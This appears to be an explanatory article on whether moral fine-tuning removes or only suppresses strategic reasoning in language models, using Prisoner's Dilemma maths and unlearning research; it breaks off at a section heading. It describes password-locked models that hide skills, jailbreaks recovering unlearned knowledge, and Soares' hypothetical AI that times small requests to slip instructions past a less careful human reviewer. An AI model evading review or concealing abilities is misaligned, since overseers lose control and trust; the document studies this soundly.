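# Does Moral Fine-Tuning Remove Strategic Reasoning from Language Models or Only Suppress It?

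## What are moral fine-tuning and strategic reasoning?

Moral fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on an objective that scores the moral quality of its actions or reasoning. Strategic reasoning is working out what others will do and, based on that, which action best serves a given goal. Both matter in games where the selfish choice hurts someone else. Moral fine-tuning has stopped language models from making that choice in simple games, but this change in behavior doesn't show what happened to their strategic reasoning. A model may have lost the ability, kept it without acting on it, used it for another goal, or never had it.

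In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on a game in which each of two players can either cooperate or betray the other for a larger gain. They deducted 3 points of reward whenever the model betrayed a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. Over 1,000 training episodes, it learned to avoid such betrayals almost entirely. They used the same prompt throughout, asking the model which action would bring the highest possible score and telling it not to explain. The cooperative answer, "action1", therefore doesn't show whether the model can still work out that "action2" earns 4 points against a cooperating partner while "action1" earns 3.

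The researchers do not claim that moral fine-tuning removes strategic reasoning. In one version of the experiment, they first trained the model to play selfishly and then switched to a moral reward. They call the result "unlearning", by which they mean a change in the model's priorities rather than the removal of knowledge. They also leave open to what extent models this small can make strategic decisions at all.

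### Language models and their training

A language model takes in a text and scores every token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. The model picks one token, usually a high-scoring one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces both one-word and long answers this way.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a mid-sized model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 48 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The model keeps a list of 5,120 numbers for each token of the text, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. Each layer has 40 attention heads, which carry information from one token to a later one. For example, a head can copy information about a number in the payoff table to the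 end of the prompt. Another part of the layer works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the final token's list into a score for each of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities.

In the betrayal game, a model's output shows only which of two actions it picked. A model that gives "action1" a probability of 0.51 prints the same word as one that gives it 0.999, if both print their most probable answer. Tennant and colleagues also capped the answer at two tokens during training, which is the length of an action name. Any reasoning therefore has to happen inside the model's layers, where readers of the output can't follow it.

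The parameters start as random numbers. Pretraining adjusts them by having the model predict the next token in an enormous amount of text from books, websites and code. Each update changes the parameters slightly so that the model would give the true next token a higher probability. The training text includes plenty of game theory, including textbook answers. This is why Tennant and colleagues left the words "Prisoner's Dilemma", "cooperation" and "defection" out of their prompt and gave the two actions meaningless names.

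Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's text-prediction training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, each pairing a prompt with the response the trainers want. Instruction tuning uses such pairs, often followed by reinforcement learning, to turn a text predictor into an assistant that does what users ask. The "it" in Gemma2-2b-it means the model is instruction-tuned.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own response instead of being given a ready-made one. A rule assigns the response a number, called the reward, and the update makes responses with better-than-expected rewards more probable. Tennant and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that keeps each update small. They also added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's token probabilities, because a model that does so can lose its ability to use ordinary language. A moral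 reward is the part of the reward that depends on a stated moral rule or on everyone's welfare, rather than on the agent's own payoff.

In an experiment like this one, the reward depends only on the model's action. A model that calculates the gain from betrayal and forgoes it gets exactly the same reward as a model that has learned to print "action1" whenever a table of points appears. Training can strengthen either habit, and the record of rewards will look the same in both cases.

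Many experiments, including this one, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For example, a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns holds 4 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, 2,000 by 64 and 64 by 2,000, which together hold 256,000 numbers. The 64 is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can take. Tennant and colleagues used rank 64 and trained about 5% as many parameters as the original model has.

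Detaching a LoRA adapter that was kept as a separate file restores the original model. LoRA can still remove an ability from the model with the adapter attached, which is the model in question here, because a small addition can either cancel a computation or leave it running and override its result.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game in the experiment is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation, where in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The prisoners came later, in a story that Albert Tucker made up for an audience of psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) also has a plainer story, about caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one; both like two caps better than one. Each must decide whether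 to hand over their own cap or keep it. Say that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. The payoffs are then the ones that Tennant and colleagues used, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 4 by keeping his and 3 by giving it away. If Rose keeps hers, Bill gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it away. Bill is one point better off defecting, or keeping his cap, whatever Rose does. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Rose, so if both follow their own interest, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

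Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops to a payoff of 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise their payoff to 4 by defecting.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the argument from dominance requires only that each player knows their own payoffs. A model that defects in a single round has therefore shown, at most, that it can compare numbers in a table, which takes much less than strategic reasoning.

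Repetition makes the game harder because each move can affect what the other player does later. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It won a tournament of computer programs organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, then won his second, whose 63 entrants all knew the results of the first. But in a later tournament that closely replicated Axelrod's, it finished fourteenth out of fifty. Tit-for-tat remains useful in experiments on language models because it rewards cooperation, punishes betrayal and forgives, while using only the opponent's last move.

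### The parts of strategic reasoning

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) defines strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action "by predicting and adapting to the actions of others". *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark built from games, also includes understanding how one's own choices will influence others' responses. Both definitions combine several abilities. A model can be good at some and bad at others, and a training method might well damage one without affecting the rest.

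The player has to read the payoffs, which means finding the right cell in the table and knowing which points belong to which player. It has to predict what the other player will do, based on their past moves, their interests or both, and find the best reply. If the game has more than one round, it also has to plan ahead, because the best reply in one round may lead to worse results in later ones. In some games, it has to conceal its intentions or what it knows.

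An older experiment illustrates the first few parts. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) gave a code-writing model of that time 35 simple two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When asked directly for its move, the model found the best reply in 10 games. They then added two worked examples to the prompt, which went through the possible actions, worked out the value of each and compared them. The score rose to 35. It was 23 when the examples left out the steps that search through the actions, and 31 when they left out the steps that assign values. The model's parameters did not change, so the first result understated what the model could do with help. It is harder to say how far the examples drew out an ability and how far they taught a procedure.

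A model can also choose good moves without correctly identifying its opponent. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Tracking Representations* played 30-round games against five kinds of fixed opponent. Before each move, it wrote out its reasoning, typically reviewing the history, forming a hypothesis about the opponent and calculating expected payoffs. Against an opponent who moved at random, it named the right type only 26% of the time by the end of its reasoning, yet gave the best action an average probability of 0.87. Constant defection is the best strategy against a random player, and the model also tended to defect when it was unsure. Scoring only its moves would therefore have wrongly suggested that it could recognise a random opponent.

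The opposite failure also occurs, in which a model has much of the relevant information but uses it poorly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy or private card, from the internal activations of three open models. In most tests, the classifiers' predictions were more accurate than the models' own answers. In about 95% of games, acting optimally on those predictions would have earned more than the models' actual moves did. A morally trained model that passes up a profitable move might also be using its information poorly, for reasons unrelated to morality.

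Concealment is the part of strategic reasoning that sounds most like a vice, and in some games it is one. *When Agents Lie* (2026) has each agent make a private plan, announce an intended action to the others, and then make its real choice. Researchers can compare the three to detect deception, such as when an agent plans one action and announces another. But Sobotka and colleagues also used The Chameleon, a party game in which all players but one know a secret word and each gives a one-word clue. The player who doesn't know the word tries to hide that, while the others try to show one another that they know it without revealing it. Every player conceals something, but this wrongs nobody because they all agreed to play a game that requires it.

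The other parts of strategic reasoning can also serve either selfish or cooperative aims. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' examples, a negotiator notices that the other side has picked the book over the balls nine times out of ten, and infers that they like books. That inference is as useful for finding a division that suits both sides as it is for getting more out of the other side. Following moral rules also requires some of these abilities. A player cannot follow the rule "do not betray a cooperator" without noticing what the other player did, and a player who aims for everyone's welfare must often predict what the others will do. Moral fine-tuning that removed all strategic reasoning would therefore remove much of what a moral agent needs.

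### When cooperation pays

In the repeated game, a model's cooperation is not evidence that it no longer reasons strategically. A short calculation shows where that inference fails.

Let d be the probability that, after any given round, another one follows. The second round then takes place with probability d, the third with probability d², and so on. A player who cooperates steadily with a tit-for-tat partner earns 3 points in every round, so the expected total is 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which comes to 3/(1−d). A player who defects steadily earns 4 in the first round, before the partner has anything to copy, and 1 in every round after that, for an expected total of 4 + d/(1−d). Cooperation does at least as well when

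3/(1−d) ≥ 4 + d/(1−d).

Multiplying both sides by (1−d) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, and so d ≥ 1/3.

A player could instead alternate between defecting and cooperating. Tit-for-tat copies the player's previous move, so the player earns 4 in the first round, 0 in the second (cooperating just as the partner retaliates), 4 in the third, and so on. The expected total is 4 + 4d² + 4d⁴ + …, or 4/(1−d²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much when 3(1+d) ≥ 4, so the threshold is again d = 1/3.

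| Chance of another round | Steady cooperation | Steady defection | Alternation, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.17 |
| 1/3 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 13.00 | 21.05 |

The two thresholds agree because handing over a cap always loses the giver 1 point and gains the receiver 3, whatever else happens. Against tit-for-tat, a cooperative move therefore loses 1 point now and gains 3 in the next round, if there is one, so it is worth making when 3d is at least 1. This holds for every cooperative move separately, so once d reaches 1/3, no pattern of moves can beat steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the name "exchange games" for games with this structure, in which the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to the same sum as the other two (here 3 + 1 = 4 + 0). Other versions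 of the dilemma lack this structure. If the top payoff is 5 instead of 4, for example, steady cooperation overtakes steady defection at d = 1/2 but overtakes alternation only at d = 2/3.

A player who cares only about points and reasons perfectly will cooperate with tit-for-tat whenever the game is likely enough to continue. Two tit-for-tat players are then in a Nash equilibrium. Two unconditional defectors are also in one, so an experimenter cannot use Nash equilibrium alone to determine what a strategic model should do.

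Steady defection against tit-for-tat is not a Nash equilibrium, though Tennant and colleagues call it a classic one in the opening experiment, where their model learned to defect after training on the game's own points. Steady defection is a best reply to tit-for-tat only if d is no higher than 1/3, and tit-for-tat is never a best reply to steady defection, because it gives away a point in the first round. Their prompt also doesn't specify d. It contains the payoffs, the last round's moves and an instruction to get the highest possible score. Someone who takes this as a question about the coming round should answer "action2", while someone who expects a long series with a partner who reciprocates should answer "action1". A model that has learned to obey a moral rule, or merely to print that word, would also answer "action1".

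Other experiments do fix the chance of another round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments between language models and classic strategies in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing tit-for-tat would earn more on average by cooperating than by defecting when that chance was 10% or 25%, but less when it was 75%.

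A player can also cooperate to find out what kind of opponent it faces. Adaptive Pavlov, a program that won one of the later tournaments, played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switched to the strategy that did best against that type. *Tracking Representations* describes a game in which the model cooperated for seven rounds with an opponent who always cooperates, then defected in the remaining 23. Someone who saw only the first seven rounds would have judged the model cooperative. That early cooperation may have resulted from a mistake rather than from goodwill or cunning, since in the first rounds the model sometimes took this opponent for another type and reasoned from there that it should cooperate.

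A player's moves are better evidence of strategic reasoning when the length of the game is known. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares games with a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75 to games of exactly one, two or four rounds, which have the same average lengths. In a four-round game against tit-for-tat, the most profitable plan is to cooperate three times and defect in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. This plan earns 13 points. A player who cooperates in all four rounds earns 12, and the moves do not show whether that player noticed that defecting last would earn one more point.

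## What would count as removing, suppressing or keeping an ability?

After moral fine-tuning, a model's strategic reasoning can be in one of four conditions. It is removed if restoring it by any method takes at least as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. It is suppressed if it is still in the network but does not determine the default output, which is what the model produces when nobody makes a special effort to get something else. It is redirected if the model still uses it, but for a different goal, such as everyone's welfare. The fourth possibility is that the model never had it.

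Bill, the cap owner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, might hand his blue cap to Rose for any of four reasons. He might have forgotten how to work out which choice would leave him with more. He might work out that keeping the cap would, but hand it over anyway. He might think as hard as ever, but about what is best for him and Rose together. Or he might never have understood the game. Rose gets the cap in all four cases, but in a model the four lead to different results in other tests.

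| | Default play | Play under elicitation | Relearning speed | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | Moral answers or plain errors, whatever the payoffs | No better than a control with the same help | No faster than the control | No more information about the best selfish move than in the control |
| **Suppressed** | Moral answers, even where another move pays more | Close to the original model's score | Faster than the control | The best selfish move is often readable but does not decide the answer |
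| **Redirected** | Varies with payoffs and partner, as the new goal requires | Close to the original's score once the help restores the old goal | Faster than the control | Payoffs and predictions about the partner are readable, and changing them changes the answer |
| **Absent from the start** | The same weaknesses as in the original model | Original and fine-tuned model both no better than the control | No faster than the control, for either model | No sign of the skill in either model |

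A model as small as Tennant and colleagues' may never have had the ability that fine-tuning seems to have removed. A claim of removal therefore requires testing the original model too, with the same help the fine-tuned model gets, and finding that it had the ability.

The column on activations is the hardest to use. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model can add if any of its circuits can add, whether or not that circuit is ever active. A suppressed skill could be dormant in this way, and then the activations on an ordinary prompt would show no trace of it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, mention such a case from unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen material. One unlearning method disturbs the model's activations on dangerous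 topics. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from activations, then do poorly on those topics, but people can still get the information out with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training.

Since training may damage one part of strategic reasoning and spare the rest, each part needs its own verdict.

### When does a model have an ability?

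Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell a model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't give it a French–English dictionary. Gandhi and colleagues' worked examples fall somewhere between these two, since they supplied a procedure but no answers to the games in the test.

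This definition excludes abilities that only further training can bring out. A developer who publishes a model's parameters has to worry about those too, because anyone can then retrain the model. A claim that an ability has been removed should therefore hold under retraining as well as prompting.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In their sense, a model tries to add if adding best explains its output, whether or not it has mental states. They suggest testing this by checking that the output changes when the sum changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24,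 so the model wasn't adding.

The same test works for the betrayal game. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 points to 5, a model that is trying to maximise its points against a cooperating partner should switch from "action2" to "action1". Reversing the order of the rows in the payoff table should not change its choice. A morally trained model that prints "action1" throughout ignores the change in payoffs. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it isn't trying to maximise its points, so its low score is not evidence that it lacks the ability to do so.

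A claim about an ability also needs to state the range of inputs it covers. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds correctly only up to its limit. Similarly, fine-tuning might leave a model unable to find the best reply in a payoff table with meaningless labels but still able to find one in a story about two petrol stations in a price war.

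### Measuring recovery

Let S be the score on a test of strategic skill, in which a model has to find the best move for itself. Then

recovery = (S elicited − S default) / (S before − S default).

Here S before is the original model's score, S default is the fine-tuned model's score without special help, and S elicited is the fine-tuned model's score with that help. A recovery of 0 means the help restored none of the lost score, and 1 means it restored all of it.

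In an invented example, a model scores 80 before moral fine-tuning and 20 by default afterwards. Researchers then retrain it briefly on solved games, and it scores 74. Recovery is (74 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 54/60 = 0.9.

The solved games may have taught the skill afresh, so the score of 74 is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. To check, the researchers give the same retraining to a control, a comparable model that never had the skill. If the control reaches only 35, the games help a model much less when it starts from nothing, so the fine-tuned model must have kept most of what it needed. If the control also reaches 74, the games are enough to teach the skill from scratch, and the fine-tuned model may have kept everything or nothing. The researchers then have to repeat the test with less retraining.

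The control's score can also replace the default score in the formula. If the control scores 35, the result is (74 − 35)/(80 − 35), or about 0.87. If the control scores 74, the result is 0, which in this version means that the test found no sign of a retained skill, though the model may still have one.

The original model needs the same retraining, because it may improve too. Deeb and Roger divide the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining by that of the original model after the same retraining. If the original model in the example improves from 80 to 90, the recovery above falls from 0.9 to 54/70, or 0.77. But Deeb and Roger's ratio doesn't subtract a starting score. On a test with four options per question, a model that only guesses gets 25% right, which would count as a recovery of 0.31 if the original model scored 80%.

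Guessing matters even more in a game with two actions, where random guessing scores 50%. A default score of 20% would then be evidence for the skill, because it is far below chance. A model can hardly avoid the best move that reliably without identifying it, though it may do so from a simple cue such as a label.

A low score may also come from general damage. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that two unlearning methods noticeably harmed models' general capabilities, and a morally trained model could fail a strategy test because it has become worse at reading tables. A test on unrelated tasks would detect this, and is needed after elicitation too. In experiments reported in *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models that had been through one forgetting method relearned the lost material within four or five passes through a handful of examples, but their accuracy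 on the material they were supposed to keep was 0%. Retraining had rebuilt one ability in a badly damaged model, which is poor evidence that the ability had survived the forgetting method.

It is hard to get a good control, meaning a model that never learned the ability in question. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a direct method, which is to label the pretraining text with a classifier, remove whatever teaches the unwanted capability and train a new model on the rest. The test was to remove medicine while keeping nearby subjects such as biology. Models learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents either loses a lot of good text or leaves many of those passages in. Strategic reasoning would be much harder to filter out than medicine because it appears in novels, football reports and family emails, often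 for half a sentence. Researchers will probably have to settle for controls that lack one narrow skill, such as winning a made-up game that no model has seen.

It also helps to have a model that certainly has the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the password brings out the ability, researchers know it is there and can check whether an elicitation method finds it without the password. If a method regularly misses skills in password-locked models, its failure to find a skill in a morally trained model is only weak evidence that the skill was removed.

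### Removed, at what budget?

Every test limits the number of attempts, prompts or training steps, and raising the limit can change the verdict. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by how likely a model is to solve them with limited computation, from practically never to reliably. Suppose a model finds a winning plan once in 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who allows 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who allows 1,000 has about a 63% chance, so the two may well report opposite results.

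Retraining has the same problem. Jain and colleagues trained small models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After one version of the fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model whose pretraining data had no twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the shares were 75% and 81%. The gap at 30 steps is good evidence of suppression, but a researcher who tested the models only after 3,000 steps would have missed it.

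The method matters as well as the amount. Greenblatt and colleagues could often restore a locked skill with one good demonstration, but when they used only rewards, they sometimes failed because the model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

One method that recovers the ability with little effort, while a control does much worse, is enough to show that the ability survived. If every method fails, a better prompt might still recover it, so "removed" here means only "not recovered by the methods tried, with the effort allowed". Slow relearning isn't proof of removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that some training methods are designed to make a model harder to fine-tune, and such a model could relearn slowly with the ability intact.

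For facts, Deeb and Roger offer a stricter definition that doesn't depend on a budget. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but a model could have been trained in an imaginary world where it was founded in 1949. Unlearning has removed the date if nobody could tell from the remaining parameters which world the model came from, meaning that the mutual information between the parameters and the answer is zero. Deeb and Roger approximate this test by retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them, so any fact it gets right must already have been in the parameters.

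This doesn't carry over to strategic reasoning, which relies on truths that couldn't have been otherwise, such as 4 being more than 3. Practice on some games also improves play on others, so a model can do well on a new game because the retraining taught it the method. Deeb and Roger had to remove skill-based questions from one of their question sets. A study of strategic skill can't remove such questions, so it depends even more on its control.

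### Why the reward doesn't settle the matter

Suppose that the reward is the model's points in the game, minus a penalty p if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates again. After a cooperative round, the model can expect

- 3q from cooperating, and
- 4q + (1 − q) − p = 3q + 1 − p from defecting.

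With a penalty of p, defecting earns 1 − p more than cooperating, whatever q is. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes cooperation the best choice in that round, and Tennant and colleagues used 3. If the reward includes only the penalty and not the points, any penalty above 0 is enough to do the same.

Three kinds of model earn the same reward. One prints "action1" out of habit. Another calculates the gain from betrayal, but a learned veto stops it from betraying. A third includes the penalty in its goal, so it compares 3 for "action1" with 4 − 3 = 1 for betrayal and picks the higher payoff.

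Changing the situation can distinguish these models. If betrayal pays 10 instead of 4, the habit and the veto still produce "action1", but the model that weighs the penalty compares 3 for cooperating with 7 for betraying, and betrays its partner. If someone asks which action earns the most points, a model that calculates can answer correctly, unless the veto also covers talking about it. The vetoed calculation is suppression, and the changed goal is redirection. The habit could reflect suppression, removal or absence, because the model may still have the ability to calculate but not use it, may have lost it, or may never have had it.

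Because q drops out of the sum above, a model under this reward can choose its best move without predicting its partner's. The same is true of a reward for joint welfare, the sum of both players' points, because cooperation adds 2 to that sum whether the partner cooperates (6 against 4) or defects (4 against 2). A model that reasons strategically toward a new goal and one that cooperates out of habit would therefore play this game identically. To tell them apart, researchers need a game in which the moral choice depends on what the other player does. Two friends packing separately for a camping trip face such a game if they have room for only one tent and will be in trouble without any. Each has to guess what the other will pack, however much they care about each other.

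Some training is meant to change the model's goal. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on choices calculated from a formula for what an agent values. One version of the formula is purely selfish. The other describes an agent that behavioural economics calls *homo moralis*, which gives weight 1 − κ to its own payoff and weight κ to the payoff it would get if everybody acted as it does. In the cap game, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the moral part by 2, since everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. The agent therefore cooperates when 2κ > 1 − κ, or κ > 1/3. A model trained on such choices may learn to weigh payoffs this way, but it may instead learn only which answers go with which prompts.

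### Reasons to expect the ability to survive

Several arguments predict the outcome without an experiment. One is that training acts only on expressed behaviour. Each update changes the parameters according to their effect on the probability of the printed answer, so it creates no pressure to remove a calculation that doesn't affect the answer. Once the model prints "action1" nearly every time, its rewards are close to the expected reward and the updates shrink. Any selfish calculation that remains by then should stay.

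The argument is weak for the period before that. While the model still betrays its partner, the calculation may be what makes "action2" probable, and if so, training acts on it. Training may cut the link between the calculation's result and the model's answer, which would be suppression, or it may damage the comparison of payoffs. The argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Another argument is that fine-tuning makes small changes. Jain and colleagues put its usual learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at a tenth to a thousandth of the rate in pretraining. They trained a small network to count certain letters in a string, nearly always a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the new data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1. After fine-tuning at a low rate on such data, deleting 5 to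 15 neurons restored much of the old skill. The network had kept the old calculation and learned the new task through a small addition on top of it, which they call a "wrapper".

But small steps can add up, and a small change in the right place can have a large effect. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, Jain and colleagues saw a network's attention shift away from the letter it originally counted. How a model learned to hide a skill also matters. Greenblatt and colleagues found that tiny models trained from scratch to hide a skill needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it in fine-tuning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes less than pretraining does, though these models only composed simple functions on digits.

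A third argument for expecting the skills to survive is that they are useful elsewhere. A model that can't compare numbers, predict people or plan ahead will fail at bookkeeping, customer service and chess. But this protects the skills during training only if the training includes tasks that need them. Tennant and colleagues' model only played the game, for 1,000 episodes. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the original model's word choices, nothing in that training would have penalized it for becoming bad at chess.

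Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, takes the point about usefulness much further in his essay *Deep Deceptiveness*. He imagines an advanced AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays, which happen because people are reviewing them. It can't think about getting round the review, because the training blocks such thoughts. So, as it usually does when stuck, it translates the problem into an abstract one about a network of points with weighted connections, and solves that by brute force. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. In practice, this gets the instructions to a less careful reviewer, though no single step looked deceptive.

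Soares believes that training cannot easily remove an AI's ability to work out that deception is useful, because the steps are the same ones it needs for strategy games and for routing traffic through networks. Deceiving the operators would still help the AI, and a mind that is good at discovering useful truths will tend to discover this one. His claim is about rebuilding an ability from parts, so it could hold even if training had completely removed the original. If he is right, a model that has lost an ability can regain it after becoming better at combining what it knows.

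He calls his own story fanciful and overly specific, and no experiment supports his argument. The argument also applies poorly to the models in the opening experiment, because a small model that answers in two tokens has little room to translate a problem and then translate it back. It is stronger for models that reason at length before answering.

Language models learn how lying works from their training text, according to Roger Dearnaley's *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, because people lie a great deal and the models learn to predict what people write. When Dearnaley asked ChatGPT to lie about where the Eiffel Tower is, it placed the tower in Antarctica. He argues that if fine-tuning ever produces a deceitful assistant, it will most likely have reused the deceit that the model picked up from people. Learning deceit from scratch would take much longer, because a liar has to model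 the listener and keep a false story consistent and separate from the truth. The same reasoning applies to bargaining, bluffing and betrayal, which are at least as common in human writing. It shows that a model has already learned these behaviors when moral fine-tuning begins, but not whether it retains them afterward.

### Reasons to expect it to be lost

Dearnaley also gives an argument on the other side. Suppose a network could behave in one way while being disposed to behave in another. Pretraining would weaken the parts responsible whenever the hidden disposition showed, and parts that never helped the network predict text would weaken until their parameters were used for something else. Skill at deceit survives pretraining because human text is full of deceit, so the skill keeps improving the network's predictions. Moral fine-tuning no longer rewards selfish calculation, so on this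 view the ability should fade.

Unlike an unused muscle, a network's parameters don't decay from disuse. They change only in training, so a model loses an unused ability only if further training overwrites the parameters behind it. A thousand short episodes of one game, with a penalty on drift, may not overwrite much, but months of training on many tasks that don't reward selfish calculation might. Even then, most of those tasks would probably need some prediction and planning, so the training would preserve those parts of the skill.

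Overwriting does happen, since Doshi and Stickland measured general harm from methods aimed at a limited body of knowledge. Someone who expects moral fine-tuning to leave everything else untouched has to explain why it would be so much more precise. One possible explanation is that teaching a model to print "action1" changes it far less than making it forget a field of biology.

Training will probably teach the model a habit rather than a veto, because a habit is easier to learn. If "action1" is always the moral answer, a slight push towards that word earns the full reward, while a veto has to identify the betrayal before it can block it. This explains only why the model would stop using the strategic calculation. Deleting the calculation would take further changes that don't increase the reward. Researchers can prevent the habit by varying the payoffs and swapping the labels between episodes,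 so that the moral answer is sometimes "action1" and sometimes "action2". The model then has to read the payoff table to earn the reward, so the training exercises part of its strategic reasoning.

### Is a changed disposition enough?

If a model reliably cooperates, it may not matter for safety whether its capacity for strategic reasoning was removed or only suppressed. Most people could work out how to cheat a friend but don't, and their friends trust them because of what they are disposed to do. Removing strategic reasoning would also take away abilities that a moral agent needs.

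Whether suppressing an ability is enough depends on who can access the model and what happens to it later. Doshi and Stickland found that simply rephrasing questions, or adding five worked examples to the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold on material the model had supposedly forgotten, and that training on unrelated data restored accuracy almost completely. Unrelated data can't teach the answers, so this is good evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed. It also means that a company might undo the change by accident when fine-tuning the model on its own invoices, a risk that Jain and colleagues also warn of. A changed disposition may well be enough for safety if the model stays on its developer's servers, with fixed parameters and prompts much like those in training. It is weaker protection if strangers can download and retrain the model.

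Soares sees two ways to keep his imagined AI from deceiving its operators. The first is for its thoughts never to combine in a way that reveals the advantage of deceit, which he thinks would take a far deeper understanding of such systems than developers expect. The second is to remove the advantage, so that the AI can think about deceiving its operators as hard as it likes and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. This would be redirection, and it would leave the ability fully intact. It would work only if the new goal still favors honesty in cases that training never covered. A model whose goal includes a fixed penalty of 3 for betrayal also has a changed goal, but it will betray its partner when betrayal gains it 10.

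## How do models trained on moral rewards behave?

Models trained on moral rewards soon learn to make the rewarded choice. On other prompts, their behaviour varies more. Some respond to what the other player did, some cooperate regardless, and some seem to follow the name of an action or its position in a table. A model's choices can sometimes show that it still uses a piece of strategic information, but they rarely show that it has lost that information.

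### Four rewards for the same game

Tennant and colleagues picked a small model because they wanted their findings to apply to models that run on individual devices. Each training episode starts from a made-up previous round, such as one where the model played "action2" and its partner played "action1". The model then plays five rounds against tit-for-tat, and a PPO update adjusts its parameters. In another version, two models learn by playing each other, with three rounds per update. The researchers also trained models against a partner that moves at random, one that always defects and one that always cooperates.

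They compared four rewards. Let u be the model's points in a round and v its partner's points. Let B be 1 if the model defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Formula | Better move after the partner cooperated | Better move after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | u | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 |
| **Deontological** | −3B | Cooperate, by 3 | No difference |
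| **Utilitarian** | u + v | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| **Game + deontological** | u − 3B | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 |

The margins are the same whatever the partner does in the current round. Any answer other than the two action names earns −6 instead. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, here "do not defect against a cooperator". Utilitarian ethics judges it by everyone's welfare, here the sum of both players' points.

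### What the models learned to play

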